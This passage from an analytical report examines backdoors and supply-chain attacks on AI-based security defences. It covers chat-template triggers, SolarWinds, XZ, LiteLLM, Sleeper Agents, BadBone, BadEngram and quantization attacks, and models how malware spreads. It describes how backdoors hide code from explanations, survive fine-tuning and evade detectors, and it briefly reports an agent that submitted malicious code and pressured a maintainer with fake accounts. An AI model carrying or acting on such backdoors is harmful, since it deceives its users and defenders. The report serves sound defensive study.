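The plus sign means that the hidden instruction comes before all other text, including the system operator's instructions. Models learn to give high priority to text in that position. The second line holds exactly because the attacker has not changed the weights and, without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before. A trained backdoor only approximates a clean model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

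The researchers tested 18 open-weight models from seven families on factual questions. The phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. Without it, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. Changing the software that ran the model made little difference. The altered files also passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models.

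Another experiment used a system more like a defence that repairs code. The researchers altered the template of a model that runs OpenHands, an open-source system for writing software. When a developer asked it to make an application "production ready", which was the trigger phrase, the model did so but also inserted a line that loaded a script from the attacker's server. Its explanation of the changes did not mention the line. In five trials without the trigger phrase, the generated files contained nothing unusual.

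Results varied more on a standard test of agents that use tools. Two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered runs, but a third, Qwen3-8B, did so in only 19%. The method depends on the model obeying an instruction, and in most of its failed runs Qwen3-8B either kept to the user's task or reached its output limit while still reasoning.

These experiments did not test a security scanner instructed to leave certain flaws out of its report, but delivering the trigger to such a scanner looks easy. If the scanner includes the code it is examining in its message to the model, an attacker could put the trigger phrase in a comment in that code.

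The method also has limits. The hidden instruction is readable text, so anyone who compares the template with the original can find it. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for someone to review them all. The risk falls on organisations that download and run models themselves, since customers who use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models online never handle a GGUF file.

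The template is software that helps run the model, so this is a code backdoor, although its effects look like those of a model backdoor. An investigator who examined only the weights would find nothing wrong.

### SolarWinds

The best-known attack through a commercial supplier predates most current AI products. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders entered SolarWinds' own network in September 2019. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

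The intruders first made harmless changes to an Orion release, apparently to check that they could. In February 2020 they installed a program on the server that built Orion from its source code. CrowdStrike, which helped investigate, named this program Sunspot. When a build of Orion began, Sunspot checked that a source file matched the expected version, replaced it with a copy containing a backdoor, and put the original back once the build had finished. SolarWinds' programmers could read their source code and see nothing wrong, and the company signed the finished product as genuine.

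Customers began installing the altered update in spring 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks on each network and checked for security tools that might expose it. It then contacted the attackers using traffic that resembled Orion's own, and the attackers chose which networks to pursue.

SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of its software. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House official, said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. If both figures are roughly right, the attackers pursued about six in every thousand of the customers they could have reached. Restraint was probably in their interest, since each additional intrusion gave somebody another chance to notice. FireEye, a company that sold security products and investigated other organisations'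 break-ins, discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network.

The SolarWinds attack is good evidence for Hoffman's view of attackers' incentives. A state wanted access to well-guarded government networks and got it through Orion, a product that the networks' operators trusted. The attack is not evidence about machine-learning defences in particular, because Orion's role did not depend on a trained model.

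### XZ Utils

Open-source projects give attackers a different way in, because a stranger can become a trusted insider by doing useful work. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a free data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool maintained by Lasse Collin. In spring 2022 other accounts with little history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Many investigators suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, but the people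 behind these names remain unidentified.

Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a backdoor in February 2024. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, which a reviewer would expect to be unreadable. An altered build script extracted the code and added it to the finished program. The script was in the archive that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the public source code, so people who read only the source would have missed it. On some Linux systems, the remote login software loaded XZ's code, and the backdoor let its owner run commands there.

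Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using a surprising amount of processor time. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, and not yet the standard versions that companies run.

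The attackers spent more than two years on this, much of it on ordinary maintenance. The effort required may have limited how often anyone tried it, but AI agents could reduce that effort. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

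### Trivy and LiteLLM in March 2026

In 2026 criminals used Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security, to reach a widely used piece of AI software. Trivy checks software for known flaws, and many developers run it automatically whenever they change their code. On 1 March Aqua disclosed an earlier attack and began replacing its passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's later admission that it had not cancelled all the old ones at once. The replacement took a few days, and an intruder with one key that still worked could have used it to steal the new ones.

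On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner. It also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy on the code-hosting site GitHub, so that developers who asked for an older version received the attackers' code. The malicious scanner collected passwords and keys from the machines it ran on. Four days later the group attacked tools from Checkmarx, another security company. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, saw a deliberate pattern, because tools like these run in places likely to contain valuable credentials.

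LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface, followed on 24 March. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in the system that built and tested their software: all its steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, and the system did not require a particular version of Trivy. As they understand it, a poisoned version of Trivy ran during a security check and read the passwords, which the attackers then used to publish their own releases.

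The exact route is less certain than this account suggests. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the job running the security check could reach more than 230 secrets, which fits the explanation. But the build logs that Boost sampled from 19 to 24 March showed only a clean version of Trivy. A poisoned copy may have run somewhere else, such as on a developer's own computer. The security company CloudSEK later said more firmly, as reported in Cyber Daily, that the poisoned scanner arrived automatically through the system's package manager, but Boost's logs count against that route. The theft probably began with Trivy, since the same group attacked both projects and LiteLLM accepts the link, but it is still unclear how the attackers got from one to the other.

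TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. The first ran its malware when a program loaded one part of LiteLLM. The second ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The malware stole credentials and installed code to download more programs. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that people who used its official container image, a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

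A programming mistake exposed the malware. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which triggered the malware again, and this repeated until a developer's computer ran out of memory. To slow the response, the attackers used Dholakia's stolen GitHub account to close a public warning about the malware, and filler such as "Thanks, that helped!" made up 293 of the 334 comments below it.

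Both this malware and the XZ backdoor were discovered because they slowed a computer down. A backdoor planted by altering a model's weights would not cause a slowdown, because the altered model does the same amount of arithmetic as the original.

### What the figure of 2,500 organisations means

In August CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 automated build processes. It called this the biggest supply-chain attack ever, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. CloudSEK reached these figures by reconstructing what the stolen data contained. It warned, CPO Magazine reports, that they do not prove that the attackers broke into every organisation on the list or stole every credential, so the number of organisations actually broken into could be much smaller.

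Most of the exposure seems to have come from the five-day period that began with Trivy, so it is also misleading to call the incident a LiteLLM attack. SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were already in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Trivy was a small part of LiteLLM's build system, but thousands of other projects also ran the scanner.

The security companies on the list are the most relevant to AI-based defences. They include Cisco and Zscaler, which both use OpenAI's models in their security work. An attacker could use a credential stolen from such a company to attack its products, just as credentials stolen through Trivy apparently led to the compromise of LiteLLM. The exposure data shows that one poisoned tool could give a single criminal group credentials from many defenders, but it does not show that stolen credentials were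 used to attack a security company's products.

### The second LiteLLM attack

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new controls, including signed container images, releases through a private repository, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Attackers still published another malicious version on 21 October.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's final explanation of the attack. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental internal system. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter that system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker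 control of all the project's repositories and a way to obtain similar tokens from two engineers.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, to get bug fixes out more often. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. The altered process took its code from the repository Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system then built, signed and published the result. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

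The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes and was downloaded roughly 49,000 times, according to a count cited by the security firm Wiz. Automated systems account for many downloads of such packages, so this is not a count of victims. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that the malware looked for login files belonging to AI coding tools, including Claude and Codex, and for credentials stored in LiteLLM's own database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud accounts could run.

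In both the Trivy case and the second LiteLLM case, people knew that a credential might have been compromised but did not cancel every affected key in time. Neither attack required any knowledge of machine learning. If suppliers of AI-based defences handle their keys no better, getting access may not be the hard part for an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor in a model.

### Code backdoors and model backdoors

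All these real attacks tampered with ordinary code. The compromised SolarWinds, XZ Utils and LiteLLM releases contained code backdoors. The LiteLLM versions could fetch and run further programs as well as steal credentials, while the poisoned Trivy mainly stole credentials. None of the attacks altered a model's weights, so none is a confirmed model backdoor in a deployed security product. The evidence that model backdoors work comes from experiments.

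A model backdoor would have been a poor choice for most of these attackers. The criminals wanted credentials and money, and the spies behind SolarWinds wanted to run commands on other people's networks. A code backdoor suits both aims better. A model backdoor is mainly worth the effort for an attacker who needs a particular defence to fail at a particular moment and expects engineers to inspect the code more closely than the weights.

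An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor in an AI-based defence could use much the same access as attackers who target ordinary software. The Sunspot malware replaced one source file while SolarWinds was building its product, and a similar program could replace a file of model weights if the product contained one. Malicious code in a library like LiteLLM, which returns the model's answers, could delete a flaw from a scanner's report before anyone read it. Tests of the model alone would miss this because the model itself would still work correctly.

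## How far does one backdoor travel through the models and products built on it?

A single set of weights can end up in many products. In April 2025 Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, a language model for security work that others could adapt. Cisco made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on text about security. A vendor could fine-tune Cisco's model to sort alerts, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and sell it to hundreds of customers. Nobody has reported a backdoor in either model, but if someone had planted one in Llama, each later round of training or compression could have preserved, weakened or removed it.

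### What fine-tuning does to a backdoor

A backdoor should survive fine-tuning because the buyer's clean data never contains the trigger, so nothing in the training corrects the model's response to it. *BadPre* (2021) relied on this reasoning. In its scenario, a buyer downloads a backdoored language model, adds a few new layers and fine-tunes it for a task, and the attacker then uses the trigger against the finished product.

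Fine-tuning changes weights that the backdoor depends on, even if none of the training examples contains the trigger. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that Latent Backdoor, an older attack on image models, worked 99% of the time when the buyer kept part of the model fixed and 0% of the time when the buyer adjusted every layer.

Jin and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning of the whole model. The attacker publishes a general image model and never sees the buyer's data, but guesses the buyer's task and collects pictures like those the buyer would use. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the model on those pictures, to imitate the buyer, and searches for a faint pattern of pixels that works as a trigger on all of them. The attacker next trains the model on the expected task and the backdoor together, then trains it to stop responding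 to the trigger so that the published version looks clean. The buyer's fine-tuning undoes this final step and reactivates the backdoor.

In the main test, the buyer fine-tuned the model to sort satellite photos into 45 categories, and the attacker wanted it to label any photo with the trigger "parking lot". The trigger almost never worked on the published model, but after fine-tuning it worked 87% of the time, compared with 2–22% for four earlier attacks. This seems to be largely because the task and the backdoor were trained together. The backdoor then relies on the same internal features as the ordinary task, and the buyer's fine-tuning preserves them.

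The researchers also tried pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that ordinary inputs barely activate. Developers prune models to make them smaller, and defenders do it to try to remove backdoors.

| What the buyer does with the published model | How often the trigger works | Accuracy on ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it | 87% | 93% |
| Prunes it, then fine-tunes it | 60% | 92% |
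| Fine-tunes it, then prunes it | 20% | 62% |
| Fine-tunes it, prunes it, then fine-tunes it again | 48% | 92% |

Pruning after fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most, but it also ruined the model's accuracy. When the buyer fine-tuned again to restore it, much of the backdoor came back.

These results depend on how well the attacker guesses the buyer's task. When the buyer used satellite photos from a different collection that also had a "parking lot" category, the trigger changed the answer for 87% of photos in the other categories on one type of model, and for 49% and 40% on two other types. In another test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with photographs of house numbers and the buyer fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits. Both tasks were to recognise the digits 0 to 9, but the difference in how the images looked was enough to wipe out the backdoor, and the trigger worked only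 0.04% of the time.

Language models that write code are closer to the defences this report covers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and backdoors persisted most in the largest models. That training was meant to make the models helpful and harmless in general, so the result is weaker evidence about a vendor who fine-tunes a model to find flaws in code. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, by contrast, slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on how the attacker made it and how the buyer trains the model afterwards, so no single survival rate applies to all fine-tuning.

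### BadBone: a backdoor that waits for the buyer

Some buyers adapt a model through prompt learning, which trains an addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For an image model, the addition can be a border of coloured pixels around every picture. With the right border, a classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object can sort pictures into ten new categories, each of which uses the output for one old category. The method takes little compute, and one model can do several jobs with different borders.

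Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, built a backdoor for this situation. It takes effect only if the buyer has adapted the model by prompt learning and the picture contains the trigger, a small white square in the corner. The attacker cannot know what border the buyer will learn, so the method alternates between two steps. The attacker first learns a border as the buyer would, with the model fixed. The attacker then keeps that border fixed and trains the model's weights to minimise:

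L = γ·L(trigger) + β·L(clean) + α·L(original)

The researchers trained the model towards three equally weighted goals: giving the attacker's chosen answer to pictures with the trigger, correctly classifying ordinary pictures from the task the attacker expects, and correctly classifying pictures from the 1,000 original categories. Without the second goal, the model's accuracy on a ten-category task fell to 10.5%, about what guessing would achieve. Without the third, it could no longer do its original job. Two rounds of training took about 11.5 hours on one high-end processor.

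On ResNet50, one of three models in the main tests, the trigger worked 98.7% of the time for everyday objects, 99.2% for house numbers and 96.9% for satellite photos. Before it was adapted, a backdoored model put pictures with the trigger in the attacker's category 0.10% of the time, the same as a clean model, so a buyer who tested the download for strange responses would have seen nothing unusual.

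However, ResNet50's accuracy on its original 1,000 categories fell from 76% to 72%, which a buyer could notice by comparing it with the published figure. Its accuracy on the everyday objects after prompt learning rose from 52% to 91%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A buyer who chose between models by their scores on the new task would have picked the backdoored one, like the team in Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario.

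The researchers used the smaller ResNet18 model to test what happens when the attacker misjudges the buyer's task. Preparing with a different collection of similar photographs made little difference, and the trigger still worked 97.6% of the time. When the attacker prepared with photos of faces sorted by gender and the buyer wanted to recognise everyday objects, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 11.5% across ten categories. The buyer would presumably have rejected the model. The 79% is hard to interpret, because a model this inaccurate may put many pictures in the attacker's category even without the trigger. The attack also depends on the buyer pairing new categories with old ones as the supplier recommends, and Yang and colleagues concede that it may work less well otherwise.

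They tried six published defences:

- Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, rated all six backdoored models they examined as clean.
- MNTD uses detectors trained on 400 example models. Nearly all its detectors recognised the backdoored versions of the BiT model, but most missed the ResNet versions.
- NAD retrains a model on clean data. Afterwards the trigger still worked 99.1% of the time on ResNet50.
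- D-BR failed to remove the backdoor from the one model it was tried on, and cut that model's accuracy to 14%.
- CLP did remove the backdoor from that model, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52%.

The CLP result may be a fairly good outcome for the buyer, although the researchers count it as a failure and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes the cleaned model as too degraded to rely on. A clean ResNet18 scored only about 54% on the same task after prompt learning, so CLP may have removed little more than the extra skill that the attacker had added. This is one result on one model and needs repeating.

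Help Net Security reports that researchers have no record of this attack in deployed systems. Nobody has tried it on a malware classifier or an alert sorter. Guessing the buyer's task might be easier with a malware model, because almost everyone who adapts one wants to separate malicious files from harmless ones. Adding the trigger would probably be harder, because it can break the malware, as Severi and colleagues found. Because the weights stay frozen throughout, *BadBone* provides no evidence about buyers who fine-tune them.

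### BadEngram: changing 0.019% of a model

Some recent language models store a large table of learned values alongside the main network. The model looks up short sequences of words or word fragments from its input in this table and adds what it finds to its calculation. Leaving out some details, one such step is:

h′ = h + g·W·e

Here h is the model's internal state, e is the values from the table, W is a grid of weights that transforms them, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much they count. The lookup depends only on the text, so the same trigger phrase always retrieves the same entries.

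In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in this part of the model. Some of them had also worked on the chat-template attack. In their largest test, they tried to make Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model released in August 2026 with 176 billion weights, comply with harmful requests whenever the string "ZQV-7192" appeared. They trained only the weights that transform the table's values and control the gate, which make up 0.019% of the model, and left the main network and the table unchanged.

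On 115 harmful requests not used in training, the model complied 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. A second version, trained and tested on another set of requests, complied with 64.0% of 50 requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. A phrase of three ordinary words also worked as a trigger 67.0% of the time. The second version answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the clean model, so ordinary use would hardly have revealed the change.

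*BadEngram* calls its backdoor persistent, but only in the sense that it survives saving and reloading the model. The researchers did not fine-tune, merge or distil the backdoored model, so the paper shows how small a backdoor can be and where it can hide, but not how far it would travel. One result on a much smaller test model suggests that the backdoor could be fragile. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time when the researchers altered the table and the surrounding weights together, but less than 1% of the time when they combined either altered part with a clean version of the other.

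Some designs allow a supplier to distribute the table separately from the main network, and a security company that verified only the main network would miss this kind of tampering. The resulting behaviour is less relevant to defence, since nobody has tested whether such a small change could make a scanner leave a chosen flaw out of its report.

### Merging, compression and distillation

Developers often combine several fine-tuned versions of the same pre-trained model by mixing their weights. Write θ₀ for the original weights, θᵢ for the weights of version i, and λᵢ for the share that version gets. A common recipe is:

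merged weights = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

If one of five versions has a backdoor and all five are merged in equal shares, the merged model keeps only a fifth of the change that created the backdoor, which is often too little for it to work. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora and colleagues used merging as a defence and cut the success of backdoors in language models by about 75% on average. Attackers can plan for this dilution, and *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor designed to survive it. The formula also suggests that merging protects much less against a backdoor in the original model. That backdoor is part of θ₀, which the recipe keeps in full, so it would be only as weak as fine-tuning had already made it.

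Compression usually means rounding a model's weights so that they take up less memory. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can exploit this rounding, because many slightly different sets of weights round to the same compressed model. The attacker first trains a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the bad behaviour out of the full-size model while keeping the weights within those limits. The published model behaves well, but the bad behaviour returns when a user compresses it. A vendor who tests only the full-size model and ships the compressed one would miss the bad behaviour.

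Distillation trains a new model on an old model's outputs, so the new model doesn't inherit any weights. If those outputs come from ordinary inputs, they contain no examples of the trigger's effect, and an ordinary backdoor has no obvious way to reach the new model. One reason for doubt comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Cloud and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to like owls too, but generally only when both had started from the same pre-trained model. The experiment transferred a general preference rather than a backdoor with a trigger, and Jin and colleagues list distillation among the tests still to be done on their backdoor.

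In tests, repairing a backdoored model by distillation from a clean one cut the trigger's success rate to below 4%. When the buyer then fine-tuned the repaired model, the rate rose again, to as much as 47%.

### Copies and hosted models

The steps described so far matter when developers copy weights. Each copy can differ from the last, so a backdoor may weaken or disappear. When a supplier hosts a model and customers send it requests, they all use the same weights, so a backdoor works equally well for every customer.

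When Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it said that developers had built more than 100,000 models on the Qwen family. These descendants are spread across Qwen models of many sizes and versions, so no single set of weights has that many, and most have nothing to do with security. Since the hardiest backdoors work only when the attacker has guessed the task, a backdoor aimed at malware detection would probably be active in very few of them. The number of descendants is therefore an upper limit on a backdoor's reach but a poor guide to its likely size.

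Hosted models have fewer direct customers, but many of those customers sell security products to others. The security market is also concentrated. According to Gartner, about 40% of 2023 revenue from software that protects companies' computers went to Microsoft and about 15% to CrowdStrike. A backdoor in either company's main product could therefore reach a large part of the market without having to survive fine-tuning, though these shares don't show which products use the same model.

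### One flaw shared by a thousand agencies

If a thousand government agencies each face a 1% chance that their defence fails this year, and the causes are independent, about ten of those defences will fail. The chance that more than 20 fail is below 0.2%, and the chance that all of them fail is effectively zero (0.01 to the power 1,000).

Now suppose all the agencies use the same model, and the only danger is a 1% chance that it has a backdoor that somebody uses against all of them. The average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no agency fails and a 1% chance that all thousand do.

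Real agencies fall somewhere in between, since they share some software and not the rest. For n agencies that each fail with probability p, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

√( n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ] )

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3 when ρ is 0, about 32 when ρ is 0.1, and about 99 when ρ is 1. Even a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between agencies makes the standard deviation about ten times as large as it is with no correlation.

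A thousand failures at once are probably much worse than a hundred separate incidents of ten failures each. When ten agencies fail, the others can lend staff and take over urgent work, and there are enough specialists to investigate. If every agency fails in the same week, none can help the others. So even a government that cares only about average harm probably has reason to prefer the smaller incidents.

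The calculation also assumes that sharing a supplier leaves the 1% risk unchanged, which is doubtful. A large supplier can afford better security than most agencies. If it brought the risk down to 0.1%, the average would fall from ten failures to one, although all thousand agencies could still fail together. But a supplier that guards a thousand agencies is also a much more attractive target. An attacker with access to all of them may use it against only a fraction, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

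### Two accidents

Two recent failures show how many organisations can depend on one supplier. Neither was an attack.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its security software for Windows computers. The update, a small configuration file that specified what the software should look for, made Falcon read memory it should not have read. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among the worst affected, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The fault was in ordinary software, but a vendor could send out new model weights just as widely.

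In June 2026, Anthropic turned off its hosted models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because US export controls barred all foreign nationals from using them and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this finding justified a recall (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

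Anthropic's other models kept running during the shutdown, and so did the older Mythos Preview for some of the roughly 200 organisations that had it. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept their access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Similarly, a backdoor introduced while training one version may be absent from earlier versions, so customers of the same supplier may not all be exposed at the same time.

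### Can one supplier repair everyone?

Defenders of large suppliers can reply that the same concentration makes repairs fast. When one customer notices something odd, the supplier can protect all the others, whereas agencies that each used a different product would have to find and fix their flaws separately.

The Mythos case supports this for hosted models. While the models were off, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and it applied to every Fable 5 user as soon as the model returned. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before. A supplier that knew a backdoor's trigger could similarly filter it out, or move everyone to an older model while it retrained the new one.

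Repairs are slower when the product runs on customers' own machines. CrowdStrike's correction was ready in 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download it. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 97% of the affected software was running again after six days. Copied open weights are even harder to replace. The original developer can publish a clean version but cannot recall the old one, and may not know who has built on it. Developers who did would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new weights and then persuade their own customers to switch.

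Fast repair also helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious within minutes because computers crashed, while the SolarWinds backdoor went undetected for more than half a year. Suppose a backdoor exposes a group of agencies for 200 days before anyone finds it. If repairing them all takes one day, each is exposed for 201 days. If it takes a month, each is exposed for 230, so the faster repair shortens the exposure by only about 13%. It also doesn't keep out intruders who have already used the backdoor to set up other ways in.

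## Could malware written for the backdoor spread beyond its target?

The longer a backdoor stays open, the more chances malware written for it has to spread beyond its target. Hoffman raised this possibility but did not explain how it would happen. Whether the malware spreads depends more on the malware itself than on the backdoor, because a backdoor in a detector does not copy anything between machines.

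### A blind spot is not an infection

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in a malware classifier that a thousand organisations use. To infect any of them, the attacker still has to get a malicious file onto a machine, through an unpatched flaw, a stolen password or an employee who opens an attachment, and the file has to run. The backdoor only stops the classifier from blocking files that carry the trigger, but it does this at all thousand organisations, including those the attacker has no interest in.

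Malware can spread beyond its target by accident only if it copies itself to new machines without a person choosing them. Many intruders work by hand. They log in, look around and install their tools on the machines they want, as the SolarWinds intruders did on the networks they chose to pursue. Such tools stay where the intruders put them, even if many other networks have the same backdoor.

Malware often receives commands from a server on the internet, and a good network detector may notice the traffic. Hoffman suggests that an attacker facing such a detector may prefer malware that operates autonomously, but warns that its effects are more likely to spread beyond the target network without human control.

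A backdoor in a defence that can change a network or its software could help malware spread, as in Hoffman's example of a response system that connects an infected machine to others. A code-repair agent could add a flaw to a program that other organisations install, making them vulnerable before any malware reached them. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) that a message could make AI email assistants copy it into their replies and so pass it on to other assistants. Their experiment did not involve a model backdoor, but a backdoored agent that copied its own trigger into whatever it wrote could spread the trigger without any conventional malware.

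### When does an outbreak grow?

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, which for malware is the average number of other machines each infected machine infects. If R is below 1, each round of infections tends to be smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out, but above 1 the outbreak can grow until it runs short of vulnerable machines or somebody stops it.

For self-copying malware, a simple version is:

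R = machines reached × share on which the exploit works × share whose defences let it through

Suppose each infected machine reaches 20 others, the exploit works on 30% of them, and defences stop 90% of the attempts. Each infection then causes R = 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6 new infections on average, so the outbreak dies out. One infected machine leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 infections, including the first.

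Now suppose that a share s of machines runs a defence that is blind to this malware, while the rest still stop 90% of attempts. The formula becomes:

R = 6 × (0.1 + 0.9s)

This passes 1 when s is about 7.4%.

| Share of machines with the blind defence | R | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | Dies out after about 2.5 infections on average |
| 5% | 0.87 | Dies out after about 7.7 infections on average |
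| 7.4% | 1 | The threshold |
| 15% | 1.41 | Can grow, with about 6 new infections in the fifth round |
| 40% | 2.76 | Can grow, with about 160 new infections in the fifth round |

The last two rows only illustrate how large one supplier can be. They use CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's approximate shares of 2023 revenue, not their shares of machines.

All the inputs are illustrative, and changing them can move the threshold considerably. Malware that reached 50 machines would have an R of 1.5 without any backdoor. If it reached only three, R would be at most 0.9 even if no defence detected it. An automatic response system that increased the number of machines within reach from 20 to 40 would raise R from 0.6 to 1.2, even with every detector working normally.

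The formula also assumes uniform mixing, which means that an infected machine is equally likely to reach any other machine. Real networks aren't like that, and companies tend to install the same product on all their computers. In a large company where every machine runs the blind defence, each infected machine might reach 18 others inside the company and two outside. R would start at 5.4 inside, so the malware would soon infect most of the machines it could. Each of those machines would cause only 0.06 infections outside, where nobody uses that defence. But a thousand of them would cause about 60, and the outside total would reach about 150 before the malware died out there. Malware can therefore do real damage in places where it could not keep spreading on its own.

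### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a well-documented example of malware that spread beyond a precisely chosen target. It sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, by changing the code on the Siemens controllers that ran them. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, though neither has acknowledged this.

The controllers Stuxnet targeted were not connected to the internet, so it had to reach them on a USB stick or in an engineer's files and then work without instructions. Its builders therefore made it copy itself. An early version spread only through the project files of Siemens' engineering software. Later versions also used USB sticks, shared folders and several Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched.

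The *Stuxnet dossier* from the security company Symantec, updated in February 2011, counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, about 40% of them outside Iran. Stuxnet recorded details of each computer it infected, so the researchers could trace part of its route. They followed 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Stuxnet spread over local networks and removable drives, but those 12,000 infections covered 1,800 network domains. Symantec concluded that it had escaped through the organisations' work with partners.

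Stuxnet was deliberately designed to copy itself, and its wider spread was probably a side effect that the attackers accepted. Symantec called the spread "collateral damage" and suggested that the attackers may have considered it necessary for reaching the target. Computers elsewhere needed cleaning, but there is no known case of Stuxnet damaging another plant. It changed a controller's code only when the equipment matched a particular configuration, which kept the physical damage from spreading.

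Stuxnet also limited its copying by deleting itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers. In the infection chains Symantec reconstructed, most infected computers had passed it to only one other. The limit explains part of this, but Symantec thought the small number of recovered samples explained more. Because the limit applied to each stick and one infected computer could infect many sticks, it did not guarantee an R below 1.

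Antivirus companies began detecting Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, and that August and September Microsoft patched the main flaws it used to spread. The code was also set to stop infecting new machines after 24 June 2012, two years after Stuxnet became public.

### NotPetya

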